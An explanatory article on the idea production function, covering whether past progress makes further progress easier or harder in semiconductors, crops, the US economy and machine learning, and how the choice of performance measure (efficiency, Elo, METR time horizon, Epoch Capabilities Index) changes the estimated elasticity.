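# Standing-on-shoulders effects in machine learning: does better performance make further progress easier or harder?

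## The question and the equation used to answer it

In the economics of innovation, a standing-on-shoulders effect occurs when earlier discoveries make new ones easier to find. Machine learning, in which programs learn tasks from data, is a natural place to look for this effect because its techniques move easily from one task to another. For example, in 2017 a group at Google published the transformer, a neural-network design for translating between languages. Within a few years, researchers were using the same design to classify images and predict the shapes of proteins.

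Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, measured how much less computing power newer versions of the open-source chess program Stockfish needed to play as well as older ones from 2013 to 2024. The savings grew gradually, with small fluctuations, except in 2020, when they jumped because the developers borrowed neural-network methods.

A group can make this kind of gain only once, though. A group that has already rebuilt its translation system around the transformer gains nothing from doing so again, and has to look for its next improvement among ideas that are less obvious or take more resources to test. Jones (2019) makes the general point in *Paul Romer* that any number of people can use the same idea at once without depleting it. This applies to the transformer, but the supply of easy improvements for a given task shrinks as researchers find them. Each advance therefore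 gives researchers more to build on and leaves less to find, and the balance between these effects determines whether further progress gets easier or harder.

Quantifying that balance requires a measure of how good the technology is. In machine learning this is often a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems on which researchers compare systems. Another is algorithmic efficiency, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines as the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given capability. In the paper's example, the computing power needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so the technology went from 1 to 700 on this scale.

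Answering the question also requires a measure of research effort, meaning the researchers and computing power used to find improvements. Economists express how such quantities are related as an elasticity, which is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by one per cent and everything else stays fixed. If the elasticity of progress to performance is 0.5, a technology that is one per cent better improves half a per cent faster for the same effort.

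### The equation, term by term

Most of the work on this question uses some version of one equation, the idea production function:

dA/dt = θ A^φ R^λ

Here A is the performance level and dA/dt is the rate at which it rises, in benchmark points per year, for example. R is research effort. The constant θ (theta) converts units of effort into units of progress. The exponents φ (phi) and λ (lambda) are elasticities, as one can see by taking logarithms:

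log(dA/dt) = log θ + φ log A + λ log R

A one per cent rise in A changes the rate of progress by φ per cent, and a one per cent rise in R changes it by λ per cent.

The names for the two signs of φ come from the growth literature. When φ is above zero, past progress raises the rate of new progress, which the economist Charles Jones calls the standing-on-shoulders effect. When φ is below zero, past progress makes new progress harder because researchers find the most obvious ideas first. This is the fishing-out effect, which Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, compares to fishing in a pond stocked with only 100 fish, where each catch makes the next one more difficult. Both effects can operate at once, and φ is their net effect. An estimate of zero therefore can't distinguish a field in which nothing builds on earlier work from one in which researchers borrow heavily but exhaust their easy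 options just as fast.

The exponent λ reflects crowding at a given moment. If two laboratories unknowingly run the same experiment, the second run adds effort but no progress. Economists call this stepping on toes, and it pushes λ below one. If λ is 0.5, doubling research effort raises the rate of progress by only about 41 per cent. Crowding and fishing out are easy to confuse because either can leave a growing field with disappointing returns. But crowding eases if some researchers leave, while having fewer researchers doesn't make the remaining ideas easier to find.

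### How the exponent came down from one

Romer, whose 1990 model put the search for ideas at the centre of growth theory, set both exponents to one. He measured A as the number of designs for new goods, and research effort as the human capital (roughly, schooling and training) devoted to research. He argued that φ is positive by comparing two engineers with the same education, one working today and the other a century earlier. Today's engineer produces more because she can draw on a hundred years of solutions to design problems.

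Romer had much less support for setting φ at exactly one. He chose that value largely for analytical convenience, adding that recent history gave no evidence that research opportunities were diminishing, and he acknowledged that this made unbounded growth more an assumption of the model than a result. When φ is one, dividing the equation by A cancels A, so the percentage growth rate depends only on research effort. A constant number of researchers can then keep a technology growing exponentially forever, and doubling their number permanently doubles the growth rate.

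In *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, Jones (1995) argued that the record of the industrialised economies contradicts this prediction. He proposed a version of Romer's model in which φ is below one and sustained growth requires research effort to keep growing. But his objection rested on aggregate data, and a number of economists replied that such data could mislead. If an economy adds products as it grows, the number of researchers working on each product and what each researcher achieves may both stay flat, even while the national total of researchers rises sharply.

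Answering that reply requires looking at individual technologies, as Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) did in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* Their best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", a working paper by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), defines research productivity as the percentage growth rate of the technology divided by research effort. To measure effort, they added up the research spending of some 40 semiconductor firms and equipment makers and divided it by the wage of highly skilled workers to get an effective number of researchers. Between 1971 and 2014 this number rose 18-fold while chip density kept growing at about 35 per cent a year, so research productivity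 fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8 per cent a year.

These figures give a rough value of φ. The growth rate stays constant only if rising effort exactly offsets the slowing effect of a higher A, so λ times the growth rate of effort must equal (1 − φ) times the growth rate of performance. If λ is one, 1 − φ is 6.8 divided by 35, or about 0.2, which is the value Jones (2021) gives for Moore's law in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*. So φ is about 0.8. Cunningham and colleagues describe the elasticity in traditional industries, including semiconductors, as well below one, but this calculation puts it fairly close to one for chips.

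The direction of the result is more certain than its size. Bloom and colleagues find that research productivity fell by a factor of 8 when they count only the research most relevant to chips, and by a factor of 26 when they count more broadly. They set λ at one as a benchmark, partly because dividing spending by wages already gives less weight to less talented, lower-paid recruits. If they had used one half, they would have estimated φ at about 0.9 from the same data. Incomplete records of early research spending could also exaggerate the decline. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge this risk and tried to reduce it by including firms such as Fairchild that are no longer prominent.

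Research productivity could fall within each line of technology without falling overall if new lines keep opening, as the semiconductor followed the combustion engine. Likewise, falling returns on one machine-learning benchmark need not mean falling returns across the field. Bloom and colleagues tested this possibility on the entire United States economy, where the gains from new lines should appear in the total. Since the 1930s, research effort had risen by a factor of 23 and research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41. Jones derives a φ of about −2 from the aggregate data, again with λ set to one. New lines therefore did not offset the declines in the American economy over those decades, but they might in machine learning, a much younger field whose techniques may transfer more readily.

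### Two meanings of "harder"

A φ of 0.8 and a φ of −2 both count as evidence that ideas are getting harder to find, yet they describe quite different situations. Dividing the equation by A gives proportional progress, the percentage growth rate of performance:

(dA/dt)/A = θ A^(φ−1) R^λ

The exponent on A is now φ − 1, so proportional steps shrink as performance rises whenever φ is below one. Absolute steps shrink only if φ is below zero. When φ is between zero and one, progress therefore gets easier in absolute terms but harder in proportional terms.

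Suppose a laboratory working on a technology at level 100 adds 10 units in a year, a gain of 10 per cent. Years later the technology has reached level 200, and the laboratory puts in the same effort. If φ is 0.5, it now adds about 14 units a year, which is more per researcher than before but a gain of only 7 per cent. If φ is 1, it adds 20 units and still gains 10 per cent. If φ is −2, it adds only 2.5 units, or 1.25 per cent, so progress is harder in both units and percentage terms.

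Moore's law falls in the middle range, with a very large gap between absolute and proportional progress per researcher. Chip density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, an increase of more than two-million-fold, and the number of transistors added each year grew in the same proportion. Research effort rose 18-fold, so the number of transistors added each year per researcher grew more than 100,000-fold, while the percentage growth in density per researcher fell to one eighteenth of its starting level.

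Neither way of counting ideas is correct in general. Bloom and colleagues count ideas as proportional improvements because a steady flow of them then produces steady exponential growth, and they call this definition convenient. They remark that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would be a more accurate title for their paper. The choice of scale also matters, because a constant percentage gain in A is a constant absolute gain in the logarithm of A. Erdil and colleagues note that for some measures of efficiency, it is unclear whether the equation should use the raw series, its logarithm or its exponential.

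Authors use "easier" and "harder" in either sense, often without saying which. *Growth and Ideas* puts the dividing line at zero, so with φ at 0.5, past discoveries make researchers more effective. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply the same equation to AI algorithms but put the line at one, so with φ at 0.5, ideas are getting harder to find. The two descriptions are compatible, though they appear to conflict. Jones uses both senses in his 2021 paper. He writes that proportional improvements get harder to find in both the chip industry and the economy at large, and that in the economy "even unit improvements" do.

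The symbols vary as well. Several authors write the equation for proportional progress and use β (beta) for the drag from past success. Since β = 1 − φ, a β of 0.2 is the same finding as a φ of 0.8. Erdil and colleagues focus on the returns to research, r = λ/β = λ/(1 − φ). If effort grows by 1 per cent a year, performance grows by r per cent a year in the long run. On the figures above, r is about 5 for Moore's law. In the table, Ȧ means dA/dt.

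| Source | Performance level (A) | Research effort (R) | Performance elasticity (φ) | Effort elasticity (λ) | Constant (θ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romer, 1990 | A | H_A, human capital in research | fixed at 1 | fixed at 1 | δ |
| Jones, 2004 | A | L_A or H_A | φ | λ | ν |
| Jones, 2021 | A | R | φ or 1 − β | λ | none |
| Bloom and colleagues, 2017 | A | S, "scientists" | 1, as the hypothesis under test | 1, as a benchmark | α |
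| Erdil and colleagues | A | I | 1 − β | λ | θ |
| Whitfill and Wu | A | F(K, L), from research computing power and labour | φ | λ | θ |
| Cunningham and colleagues | A | L | elasticity ε of Ȧ to A, or 1 − β | elasticity ε of Ȧ to L, or λ | none |

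## Why an elasticity below one slows proportional progress

A 10 per cent improvement takes twice as many units of progress at level 200 as at level 100. A laboratory with constant effort therefore keeps the same percentage growth rate only if it adds units twice as fast at level 200, which happens when φ is one.

For other values of φ, the equation for proportional progress, g, shows how much the pace changes:

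g = θ A^(φ−1) R^λ

If effort is constant, θR^λ is too, and each doubling of performance multiplies the percentage growth rate g by 2^(φ−1). That factor is 0.87 when φ is 0.8, 0.71 when φ is 0.5 and 0.5 when φ is zero. When φ is one, the factor is one and g stays constant. When φ is above one, the factor is greater than one, so g rises as the technology improves.

Cunningham and colleagues call an elasticity below one "fizzling out", exactly one a "knife-edge", and above one "self-sustaining acceleration". Their elasticity is a total that also counts research done by AI systems, and it equals φ when people do all the research. In the "fizzling out" case, performance still rises without limit, even if φ is strongly negative, but more slowly than an exponential.

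Cunningham and colleagues also allow the elasticity to change over time, so a technology could accelerate for a while and then slow down. Bloom and colleagues found a similar pattern in cancer research, where the years of life saved per publication or clinical trial rose from 1975 to the mid-1980s and later fell. They suggest that in some fields ideas get easier to find at first and then harder, which a single value of φ can't easily reproduce.

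### With constant effort

To find the path that performance takes over time, divide both sides of dA/dt = θ A^φ R^λ by A^φ, so that everything involving A is on the left, and integrate. If effort is constant, φ is not one and performance starts at A₀, the result is:

A^(1−φ) = A₀^(1−φ) + (1 − φ) θ R^λ t

Erdil and colleagues derive the general version, in which effort can vary and the integral of R^λ over time replaces R^λ t. With constant effort and φ below one, A^(1−φ) grows linearly with time. The starting level matters less as time passes, so A eventually grows like t^(1/(1−φ)). This is t⁵ when φ is 0.8, t² when φ is 0.5, t when φ is zero and the square root of t when φ is −1. Exponential growth at any constant positive rate eventually overtakes all of these.

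The simplest example sets θR^λ to one, so that dA/dt = A^φ, and starts from A = 1.

| φ | Level at times 0, 2, 4 and 6 | Steps between readings | Ratios between readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1, 2.24, 3, 3.61 | 1.24, 0.76, 0.61 | 2.24, 1.34, 1.20 |
| 0 | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 2, 2, 2 | 3, 1.67, 1.40 |
| 0.5 | 1, 4, 9, 16 | 3, 5, 7 | 4, 2.25, 1.78 |
| 1 | 1, 7.4, 54.6, 403 | 6.4, 47.2, 349 | 7.4, 7.4, 7.4 |

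In the row for φ = 0.5, the technology quadruples over the first interval but less than doubles over the last. The series 1, 4, 9, 16 still curves upwards on an ordinary chart, so someone who saw only the chart might mistake it for exponential growth. Even with φ at 0.8, the level at time 6 is about 52, roughly an eighth of what it is with φ at one.

For any constant φ above one, the same equation makes A infinite in finite time, which is how Cunningham and colleagues define an intelligence explosion. If φ is 2, for example, the solution is A = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at time 1, before the table's second reading. No real technology can reach infinity, so an elasticity above one must fall at some point, but the equation doesn't show when.

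The solution also shows what happens if a field doubles its research effort and holds it there. If φ is below one, performance eventually reaches 2^r times the level it would otherwise have had, where r = λ/(1 − φ) is the returns to research. With λ at one and φ at 0.5, that is four times the level. The percentage growth rate rises at first but then falls back towards what it would have been, because over a long period it approaches 1/((1 − φ)t), which does not depend on θ or R. In Romer's case, with φ at one, the same doubling would have permanently doubled the growth rate.

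Moore's law illustrates the size of these effects. Suppose φ is 0.8, λ is one, and chip density was growing by 35 per cent a year in 1971. If semiconductor firms had never expanded their research after that, density would have risen about a thousandfold by 2014 instead of more than two-million-fold, and its growth would have slowed to about 9 per cent a year. This calculation is rough because it assumes that φ would have been the same if density had grown more slowly.

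### With growing effort

Semiconductor firms did expand their research, of course, and that is how a field can keep growing exponentially when φ is below one. Taking logarithms of the equation for g and differentiating with respect to time gives:

growth rate of g = λ g_R − (1 − φ) g_A

Here g_R is the growth rate of research effort and g_A is the growth rate of performance, which is another name for g. Growing effort pushes g up and a rising performance level pulls it down. They balance when the right-hand side is zero:

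g_A = λ g_R / (1 − φ) = r g_R

This is the steady state, and a field that starts away from it tends to move towards it. If performance is growing faster than r g_R, the rising level of performance lowers g by more than growing effort raises it, and if performance is growing more slowly, the effect of effort is larger and g rises. Near the steady state, the gap between g and r g_R closes at a rate of about λ g_R a year. For chips, with effort growing by 6.8 per cent a year and λ at one, half the gap would close in about ten years. Erdil and colleagues therefore recommend the equation for cases where exponentially growing effort should eventually produce exponentially growing performance, possibly after a period of convergence.

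Performance can grow exponentially even if φ is well below one, or negative, as long as research effort also grows exponentially. In the United States, research effort has grown by about 4.3 per cent a year since the 1930s. With λ at one and φ at −2, the formula gives productivity growth of about 1.4 per cent a year, close to the average of about 1.5 per cent that Bloom and colleagues report. We therefore can't infer φ from an exponential curve alone. A field with φ at one and constant effort could produce the same curve as a field with φ at −2 and effort growing three times as fast as performance.

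The speed at which research productivity falls is also a poor guide to how steeply returns diminish. In the steady state with λ at one, research productivity falls exactly as fast as effort grows, whatever φ is. Bloom and colleagues use this to explain why research productivity fell faster in semiconductors, at 6.8 per cent a year, than in the economy as a whole, at 5.3 per cent, even though semiconductors had far milder diminishing returns. Semiconductor research grew unusually fast, plausibly because so many industries wanted better chips that firms were willing to accept falling productivity.

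If effort stops growing and stays at its latest level, progress doesn't stop with it. Starting from the steady state, proportional progress t years later is:

g = g_A / (1 + λ g_R t)

where g_A and g_R are the growth rates before the change. Growth falls to half its former rate after 1/(λ g_R) years, so the faster effort was growing, the sooner the slowdown arrives. With λ at one, this would take about 15 years for chips and 23 years for the American economy. In a field whose research effort had been doubling every year, it would take less than a year and a half, or just under three years if λ were 0.5. If φ is above zero, absolute steps keep getting larger during the slowdown, so engineers would still add more transistors to a chip each year than the year before.

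Bloom and colleagues call the need for ever more research a "Red Queen" prediction, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run as fast as she can to stay in place. In 2017, they suggested, but did not test, that slower growth in research might have contributed to the global slowdown in productivity over the previous fifteen years.

### Should constant effort give constant percentage growth?

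The argument so far treats steady percentage growth as the natural standard, which some readers of Bloom and colleagues don't accept. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a brief commentary on their working paper, agrees that ideas are getting harder to find by that standard but questions whether it should be the benchmark. If the same researchers make the same absolute gain every year, the growth rate may be falling only because that gain is divided by a larger number each time.

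The economist Matt Clancy illustrates the objection in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, an article in What's New Under the Sun. Suppose culinary scientists invent one new recipe a year. When there are 10 recipes, the total grows by 10 per cent a year, and when there are 100, it grows by 1 per cent. Research productivity, as Bloom and colleagues define it, has fallen by nine tenths, but a new recipe takes no more work than before, so φ in the idea production function is zero.

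Clancy calls the objection reasonable and replies that many growth models already incorporate it. In these models, a fixed amount of real resources, including equipment as well as people, produces a fixed number of ideas. For example, a culinary scientist whose test kitchen and cookbooks never changed would invent one recipe a year. But as the economy grows, kitchens improve and libraries grow, so the same number of scientists should invent more.

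Bloom and colleagues show that a constant number of people can sustain exponential growth even if each unit of goods devoted to research yields a constant absolute gain. Suppose a society devotes a fixed share of its output to research, and absolute progress is proportional to the goods devoted. If the capital stock keeps pace with output, output is proportional to A × L, where L is the number of workers. Absolute progress is then also proportional to A × L, and dividing by A gives a growth rate that depends only on L.

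This is also why they divide research spending by wages, which rise along with A in these models. In a review for the OECD volume *Artificial Intelligence in Science*, Clancy gives the example of a scientist's salary that rises, adjusted for inflation, from $20,000 in 1950 to $80,000 in 2000. An industry that spends $20 million on research in 1950 and $80 million in 2000 has 1,000 effective researchers in both years. Its research effort counts as constant even though its spending can buy four times as many real goods, so one might well expect its absolute gains to grow.

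The reply is more convincing for a whole economy than for a single technology. Economy-wide productivity growth pays for better laboratories, but higher corn yields alone do very little to improve a plant breeder's equipment. The reply is also less convincing for machine learning if researchers count computing power, in physical units, as part of their effort. Holding effort constant then also holds computing power constant, so better equipment is no longer a reason to expect exponential growth.

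Clancy also replies that people care about the rate of progress because they are used to it, and that sustaining business as usual takes more and more effort. However, his examples of business as usual include both proportional and absolute progress. Computers that double in speed every few years are improving exponentially, but the "couple more bushels per year" that people expect from crops is a constant absolute gain, which is closer to the objectors' standard.

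#### The dispute over corn

In the OECD volume, Clancy also uses corn yields to explain the disagreement. Between 1980 and 2008, he writes, American agricultural research stayed roughly constant while yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre each year, from roughly 100 to 150. Growth therefore slowed from 1.5 to 1.0 per cent a year. Bloom and colleagues would call this evidence that ideas are getting harder to find, whereas their critics would point to the constant annual gain. Both sides would estimate φ as zero from these figures, but they disagree about whether "harder" means φ below one or φ below zero.

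The figures are less settled than the example suggests, and Clancy warns that the actual calculations are not so simple. What's New Under the Sun reports that research aimed at raising corn yields grew at least sixfold, and more than 20-fold if one counts only breeding and genetic engineering. The earlier figures cover agricultural research in general, so both sets could be right. But if the narrower measures are the relevant ones, it took much more research to produce the same annual gain in bushels, and ideas got harder to find by the critics' standard too.

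One can apply that stricter standard to the other cases Bloom and colleagues studied. The table gives their results as values of φ, with λ set to one. For crops, the first value is based only on research into breeding and genetic engineering, and the second also includes research on protecting crops.

| Case in Bloom and colleagues | φ | Harder in percentage terms (φ below 1)? | Harder in absolute terms (φ below 0)? |
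|---|---|---|---|
| Moore's law, 1971–2014 | 0.8 | yes | no |
| United States economy, 1930–2015 | −2.4 | yes | yes |
| Corn, 1969–2009 | −6.2; −3.5 | yes | yes |
| Soybeans, 1969–2009 | −5.3; −2.8 | yes | yes |
| Wheat, 1969–2009 | −5.8; −2.7 | yes | yes |
| Cotton, 1969–2009 | −1.5; 1.9 | only on the first measure | only on the first measure |
| Sales of listed American firms, three decades | −0.1 | yes | barely |
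| Market value of listed American firms, three decades | 0.1 | yes | no |

The objection changes the conclusion about semiconductors, but not about the American economy or most of the crops. The firm-level results are too close to zero to support either side, particularly as a lower λ would raise them. With λ at 0.5, the value would be about 0.2 for sales and about −1 for the American economy, which is still clearly negative.

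#### Linear growth in whole economies

More recent work argues for linear growth using much longer records. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) examined total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital. (The first author is Callum Jones of the Federal Reserve Board, not Charles Jones.) They fitted an exponential model and an additive one, in which productivity rises by similar absolute amounts, to American data from 1947 to 1983, then used each to predict 1984 to 2019. The additive model predicted productivity closely, while the exponential model predicted far too much growth.

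On a scale where productivity was 1 in 1947, it rose by about 0.025 a year. Growth therefore started at 2.5 per cent a year and had halved about 40 years later, when productivity had doubled. The economists also compared the models on data going back to 1890. They gave the additive model a starting weight of only 10 per cent, which rose to nearly 100 per cent as they checked each model's ten-year forecasts against the outcomes.

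The absolute steps haven't always been the same size, though. In the longer series, the annual step more than tripled between the early 1930s and 1950. In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2022) places earlier changes in the late 1600s and early 1800s, so productivity looks more like several connected straight lines with different slopes than a single line. Jones and colleagues are more cautious about other countries in a later version of the 2026 paper, claiming strong evidence of "conditionally additive" growth only for the United States and describing international data as consistent with the additive model.

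The February 2026 draft infers from the constant steps that φ is close to zero for the whole economy. That would follow if research effort had been constant, as in the recipe example, but American research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s. If absolute progress stays constant while R rises, A^φ must fall enough to cancel the extra effort, so φ = −λ g_R/g_A. With effort growing by 4.3 per cent a year and productivity by 1.5 per cent, φ is about −2.9 if λ is one and −1.4 if λ is 0.5. It would be close to zero only if λ were too, and adding researchers would then achieve almost nothing. Callum Jones and colleagues acknowledge that additive growth doesn't solve the puzzle of falling research productivity, which they attribute to the form of the idea production function.

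## Choosing measures of performance and research effort

Total factor productivity is the standard measure of performance for a whole economy, but machine learning has no standard measure, and the ones in use grow at very different rates. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) found that papers and patents on AI doubled about every ten years over the long run, whereas measures built from machine-learning benchmarks doubled every two and a half to three years. Measures of research effort vary just as much. The choice of measures can change the size of φ and sometimes its sign.

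### Four measures without a fixed maximum

A score on a single benchmark can't exceed 100 per cent, so researchers must convert it before using it to track progress over many years. Algorithmic efficiency, Elo ratings, METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index have no fixed maximum.

Algorithmic efficiency is the closest of these to productivity in economics. It has a natural zero, so ratios are meaningful: going from 1 to 2 halves the computing power needed for a given capability, and so does going from 50 to 100. Nobody observes efficiency directly, but Erdil and colleagues describe two ways to infer it. Researchers can choose a benchmark and a target score, then track how much computing power it takes to reach the target. Or they can fit a model that predicts performance from the resources used, and attribute whatever the resources don't explain to efficiency. Neither method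 is fully satisfactory, because the same innovation can save far more computing power on large problems than on small ones, and the computing power needed to pass a narrow benchmark can fall sharply while the amount needed for a broad one barely changes.

Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example of how measured efficiency can depend on the size of a training run. Suppose a model's capability equals its training compute (the computing power used to train it) multiplied by either the quality of the algorithms or the training compute, whichever is smaller. If training compute is 100 and algorithm quality is 200, capability is 10,000 and efficiency, which is capability divided by training compute, is 100. Doubling training compute raises measured efficiency to 200, even though the algorithms haven't changed. Real algorithms are not this extreme, but they cite work by Hans Gundlach and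 colleagues showing that improvements in language models have helped large training runs more than small ones. Some of the measured growth in efficiency may therefore come from bigger training runs rather than research.

Elo ratings, which come from chess, rate players by their results against one another. A given difference in ratings implies the same odds anywhere on the scale, about ten to one for 400 points. Ratios of ratings have no meaning, so a player rated 3,000 isn't twice as good as one rated 1,500. Erdil and colleagues could convert ratings into efficiency for the chess program Stockfish because its developers had measured how much it gains from running on faster hardware. They treated a gain of ΔE points as an efficiency gain of exp(ΔE/142.987), which makes 99 points equivalent to doubling the computing power.

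Without a link of this kind, Elo describes only who beats whom. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of a maths test. If your chance of outscoring someone rises from 50 to 73 per cent and then to 88 per cent, you gain the same number of Elo points each time, but not necessarily the same amount of mathematical ability.

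METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long people typically need for it, that the model completes at a given success rate, such as 50 per cent. Ratios are meaningful, since a two-hour horizon is twice as long as a one-hour horizon, but going from one minute to two may not be the same achievement as going from one week to two. The horizon has no maximum, but testers can only measure it if they have tasks long enough that the model fails some.

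The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI, the research organisation that publishes it, uses 41 of them and gives models higher scores for doing well on harder ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method, which assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

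Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply the score rises with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. Because many models have scores on several of the same benchmarks, the equation can place all the models on one scale, even old and new ones with no benchmark in common. Ho and his co-authors fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

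The data don't determine where zero is on the scale or how large its units are. The predicted scores stay the same if we add the same number to every capability and difficulty, or if we multiply them all by a constant and divide the slopes by it. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to zero and its slope to one. On that scale GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65, a rise of 66 per cent. If they had placed zero ten units lower, the models would be at 11.60 and 12.65, a rise of 9 per cent. Percentage changes in the index are therefore meaningless, and so is any elasticity calculated from the raw index.

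#### Are the steps on the index equal?

According to Epoch AI, going from 100 to 110 on the index should in theory be as impressive as going from 140 to 150, although other things people care about need not rise in proportion. The forum post disagrees and compares the index to IQ, where the spacing of scores comes from the statistical model and not from anything testers observe. *General capability* argues that if benchmarks can only rank models, they can't show whether progress is accelerating or what the returns to scale are. Answering either question requires a scale on which equal steps represent equal amounts of capability.

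Ho and colleagues provide some evidence that the spacing isn't arbitrary. They fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of METR's time horizon using about 60 per cent of the models, then tested it on the rest. Capability explained 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. When they repeated the exercise with each of the 18 individual benchmarks that had enough data, the median was 62 per cent. According to the forum post, the two measures could agree because they share a flaw, since developers design benchmarks around the models of the day. The agreement makes it less likely that the spacing is an accident of one method, but it can't show that either scale measures ability in equal steps.

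The index is least reliable at the top. Few models do well on the newest benchmarks, and Ho and his co-authors think their method probably overestimates how difficult these are. A single number also hides specialisation. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the index predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recommends the index for following the general pace of progress. It considers the time horizon easier to interpret but narrower, because that measure mostly reflects success at long coding tasks.

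Unlike efficiency, the index and the time horizon can rise either because researchers found better algorithms or because the laboratory paid for a larger training run. Anyone who uses either measure as A has to separate these two effects, or the estimate of φ will partly reflect the growth of training budgets.

### How rescaling changes φ

Suppose one paper measures performance as A and another measures it as A′ = A^k, where k is positive. The second measure ranks every technology in the same order as the first. To find its elasticity, differentiate A′ and substitute the idea production function:

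dA′/dt = k A^(k−1) dA/dt = kθ A^(φ+k−1) R^λ

Since A equals A′^(1/k), the exponent on A′ is (φ + k − 1)/k, which simplifies to:

φ′ = 1 − (1 − φ)/k

If φ is 0.5 and k is 0.25, φ′ is −1. If the technology improves from 1 to 16 on the first scale, it improves from 1 to 2 on the second. With constant effort, yearly progress quadruples on the first scale and halves on the second. A paper using the first scale would therefore report a standing-on-shoulders effect, while one using the second would report a fishing-out effect for the same events.

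| φ on the original scale | k = 0.1 | k = 0.25 | k = 0.5 | k = 2 | k = 6.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −29 | −11 | −5 | −0.5 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | −4 | −1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 0.8 | −1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1.25 | 1.08 |

In the table, changing the scale never moves φ across one. A^k always grows at k times the percentage rate of A, so if proportional progress is slowing on one scale, it is slowing on the other. Changing the scale can, however, move φ to zero or across it. For any φ below one, setting k to 1 − φ gives a scale on which φ′ is exactly zero and constant effort produces constant absolute gains. Whether absolute progress is getting harder is therefore only interesting if the units matter in their own right, as bushels of corn do.

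Rescaling also multiplies the returns to research, r, by k but leaves the effort elasticity λ unchanged. Estimates of r from two papers are therefore comparable only if both papers use the same scale. Changing units, for example from minutes to hours, only multiplies A by a constant, which affects θ but leaves φ and λ the same.

Logarithms and exponentials are not powers, and they can move the elasticity across one. If A′ = log A, the idea production function becomes:

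dA′/dt = θ e^((φ−1)A′) R^λ

The elasticity of this rate to A′ is (φ − 1)A′, which changes as the technology improves unless φ is one, in which case it is always zero. When φ is 1.5, for example, the elasticity rises from 0.5 at A′ = 1 to 2 at A′ = 4. If A′ is instead the exponential of A, A′ = e^A, the elasticity is 1 + φ/A. It is then exactly one for a technology that improves by the same amount every year (φ = 0), and above one for any technology with a positive φ.

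Estimates of φ can be badly wrong when performance is measured in Elo ratings. Suppose φ for a chess program is 0.5 when performance is measured as efficiency, and efficiency doubles with every 99 rating points. Using the raw rating as A would instead give an elasticity of about −10.5 at a rating of 3,000. If every rating on the list were 1,000 points lower, the same program would have an elasticity of about −7. Neither number describes chess programming, because both depend on the list's arbitrary starting point.

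#### Scaling laws

Scaling laws are a well-known example of a power rescaling in machine learning. They describe how a model's error falls with the compute used to train it, typically as a small power of that compute. Douglas and Verstyuk put the exponent at about 0.05 to 0.15, depending on the task, the model and the data. Halving the error takes about 100 times as much compute at an exponent of 0.15, about 1,000 times as much at 0.1, and about a million times as much at 0.05.

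If better algorithms work like extra computing power, the inverse of the error at a fixed training budget is efficiency raised to this exponent, k. With k at 0.1, a φ of 0.5 for efficiency becomes −4 for inverse error, and even the 0.8 of Moore's law would become −1. A researcher who tracks error rates is likely to find that progress is getting harder in absolute terms, even if each year's savings in computing power are larger than the last. Douglas and Verstyuk mention a larger exponent, as high as 0.6, in work on reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error. That exponent would turn a φ of 0.5 into about 0.2. Many scaling laws also include a minimum error that no amount of computing power removes, and the power relationship then holds only for the error above that minimum.

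Using the exponential of the ECI as the measure of capability has the opposite effect. Cunningham and colleagues use this measure and estimate that it rises by about 6.5 per cent for each 1 per cent increase in training compute. If algorithmic efficiency has the same effect as compute, k is 6.5, and a φ of 0.5 for efficiency becomes 0.92. Even a φ of −2 becomes 0.54. Cunningham and colleagues note that the figure of 6.5 depends on how Epoch AI scaled its index. With units twice as large, it would have been 3.25.

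### Choosing a scale

The idea production function can't hold with a constant φ for a raw performance series, its logarithm and its exponential all at once, so researchers have to choose among them. Erdil and colleagues choose using their condition for applying the equation, which is that exponential growth in effort should eventually produce exponential growth in performance. By this rule, efficiency and the time horizon can go into the equation unchanged. Elo and the ECI need to be exponentiated, because steady exponential improvement in the underlying technology appears on them as a straight line. The best models' capability on Ho and colleagues' scale did rise roughly linearly, by about 0.55 units a year, while laboratories expanded their staff and computing power exponentially.

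| Measure | What it measures | Limits on measurement | Meaningful comparison | What to use as A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency | Computing power needed for a fixed capability, inverted | Varies with the task and the size of the training run | Ratios | Efficiency itself |
| Elo rating | Results against other players | Depends on the opponents | Differences | Exponential of the rating |
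| Time horizon | Length of tasks completed, in human working time | Needs longer and longer tasks | Ratios | The horizon itself |
| ECI | Scores on many benchmarks, weighted by difficulty | Needs harder and harder benchmarks | Differences, if the statistical model is right | Exponential of the index |

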